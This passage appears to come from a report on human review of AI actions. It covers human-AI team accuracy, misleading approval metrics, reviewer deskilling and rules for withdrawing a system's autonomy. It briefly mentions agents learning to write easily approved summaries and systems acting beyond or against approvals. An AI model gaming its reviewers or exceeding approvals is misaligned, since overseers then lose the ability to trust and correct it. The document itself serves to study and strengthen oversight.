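An organisation that tested only the first and third arrangements would conclude that the AI helps its reviewers, but it needs the second to check whether the reviewers improve on the AI. The group catches more dangerous actions than any other arrangement, but it takes four times as much staff time as one person and blocks more than twice as many sound actions as the AI alone. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for decisions about chlorine doses but not for decisions about pump speeds.

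Detecting small differences takes very large tests. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing catch rates of 80% and 90%, the organisation would need about 200 dangerous cases in each arrangement. For 88% and 90%, it would need more than 3,800 in each. With 200 cases each, the second and third rows should therefore count as a tie.

### What earlier comparisons found

Researchers have made three of these four comparisons many times. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is a small effect.

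The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

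Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were small, and the review probably misses the newest models because it included only peer-reviewed papers.

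Some later work is more encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the first review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people received both explanations and feedback on results, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. The paper calls the benefit of feedback tentative. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, though that model is now old.

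Overall accuracy is also the wrong test for many approval steps. Suppose an AI judge checks 1,000 actions, misses ten of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks no sound ones. A person who can also block actions then catches four of the ten misses but wrongly blocks 45 sound actions. Together they make 51 errors instead of ten, but let through six dangerous actions instead of ten. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat detecting errors as a less demanding goal than outperforming both the person and the AI.

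### What common indicators can and cannot show

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they barely separate the best reviewer from the worst. If ten of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never reads anything approves 100%. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones approves about 94%.

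Agreement between reviewers has the same weakness, because two people who approve everything always agree, as do two who copy each other. Two careful reviewers like the one above, working independently, would agree on only about 90% of these proposals. A rise in agreement could mean that the reviewers have become more accurate or that they have started to look at each other's answers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that don't take longer as the system's work becomes more complex, for fewer disagreements with the system over time, and for reviewers who stop requesting more information when the stakes rise. These signs can show where to look, but they don't measure errors. They also become less useful once reviewers know that managers are tracking them. For example, a reviewer with a target of three minutes per review can leave the request open while doing something else.

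| Warning sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | The system is good, or reviewers have stopped reading | Plant errors, and send fewer routine requests if reviewers miss them |
| Reviews get shorter as requests get more complex | Overload or habit | Slow the system or add reviewers |
| Reviewers almost always agree | Easy cases, shared information or copying | Hide first answers and give reviewers separate sources |
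| The catch rate falls late in a shift | Fatigue | Shorten shifts and move grave decisions earlier |
| Reviewers seldom open the evidence | It is hard to reach, or they trust the summary | Put the decisive evidence in the request |
| Rejections rise suddenly | A worse system, new staff or fear of blame | Have an expert check a sample of the rejections |
| Reviewers catch planted errors but miss real ones | The planted errors are too easy or too familiar | Base new ones on recent incidents |

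### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who pass a test may fail it a year later. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is happening, yet they must still take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The failures also tend to be unusual cases, which need the most skill.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight growths. The doctors used it for only some examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in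 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. A national screening programme had paused, and the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they looked. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period. That was lower than the rate before the centres introduced the AI, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed.

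A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, not a significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors also did no worse afterwards, but some performed few examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience in the meantime.

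The two studies address different questions because the Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to an organisation whose reviewers work with an AI every day, but the evidence from it is weaker.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's steps all day gets less practice doing the work and loses track of what the agent is doing. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while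 an agent takes actions that people have to authorise.

The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence comes from people using AI to do a task, not from people who have spent months overseeing agents. Oversight can certainly be unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

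### How good the remedies are

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, having them practise without AI, and building pauses into approvals. They drew these remedies from earlier research and did not test them on people overseeing agents.

Rotation is common in jobs that depend on attention. The screeners that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study did not compare this with longer stints, so it can't show that rotation helped. Rotation could relieve fatigue within a shift, but it wouldn't restore skills lost through lack of practice. Incoming reviewers would also have to learn what happened before they arrived.

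Practice without AI addresses the loss of skill more directly, but it may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. Practice may need feedback, or difficult cases that are rare in normal work. An organisation could test this by giving half its reviewers a monthly session on old cases with known answers, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

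The evidence for pauses depends on what people do during them. Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which features that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on an AI, though users may like them less. A pause in which reviewers record their own answer is therefore more promising than a disabled button with a countdown. It should apply only to serious actions, because a one-minute pause on 200 requests would take more than three hours.

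### When to withdraw autonomy or drop an approval step

An organisation should decide before a test what result would make it change its review arrangement. Otherwise, managers who need the system running can explain away a bad result. Suppose the water system proposes 20 dangerous actions a year and the town can tolerate one a year getting through. Reviewers must then miss no more than 5% of them, and catching all 59 errors planted in a test would support the claim that they meet this limit. If they miss four of the 59, the town should have staff do the type of work tested, instead of the system, until a new arrangement passes.

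The organisation should also withdraw the system's authority over an action, without waiting for a test, if any of these happens:

- The system acts outside the limits of an approval, or carries out an action that a reviewer rejected.
- Its logs no longer show what it did.
- Reviewers can't answer within the time budget, and there is no safe state or agreed limit to rely on.
- The system has changed significantly since the last test.

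An approval step may be worth removing if it catches almost nothing that the other checks miss. If a reviewer catches none of 59 planted errors that got past the other checks, the organisation can be 95% confident that the step catches fewer than 5% of such errors. It can then compare that small benefit with the delay, the false stops and the staff time.

Before dropping the review step, the organisation should try a better request form or a lighter workload, since the reviewer may not have had a fair chance to catch errors. It should also check whether the step has another purpose. A hospital manager who catches no technical errors may still be there to speak for patients, and the law may require a second person however few errors that person finds.

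Removing a useless approval doesn't make the action safe. If that approval was the only protection against a serious error, the system should not be allowed to take the action until the organisation has a check that works.
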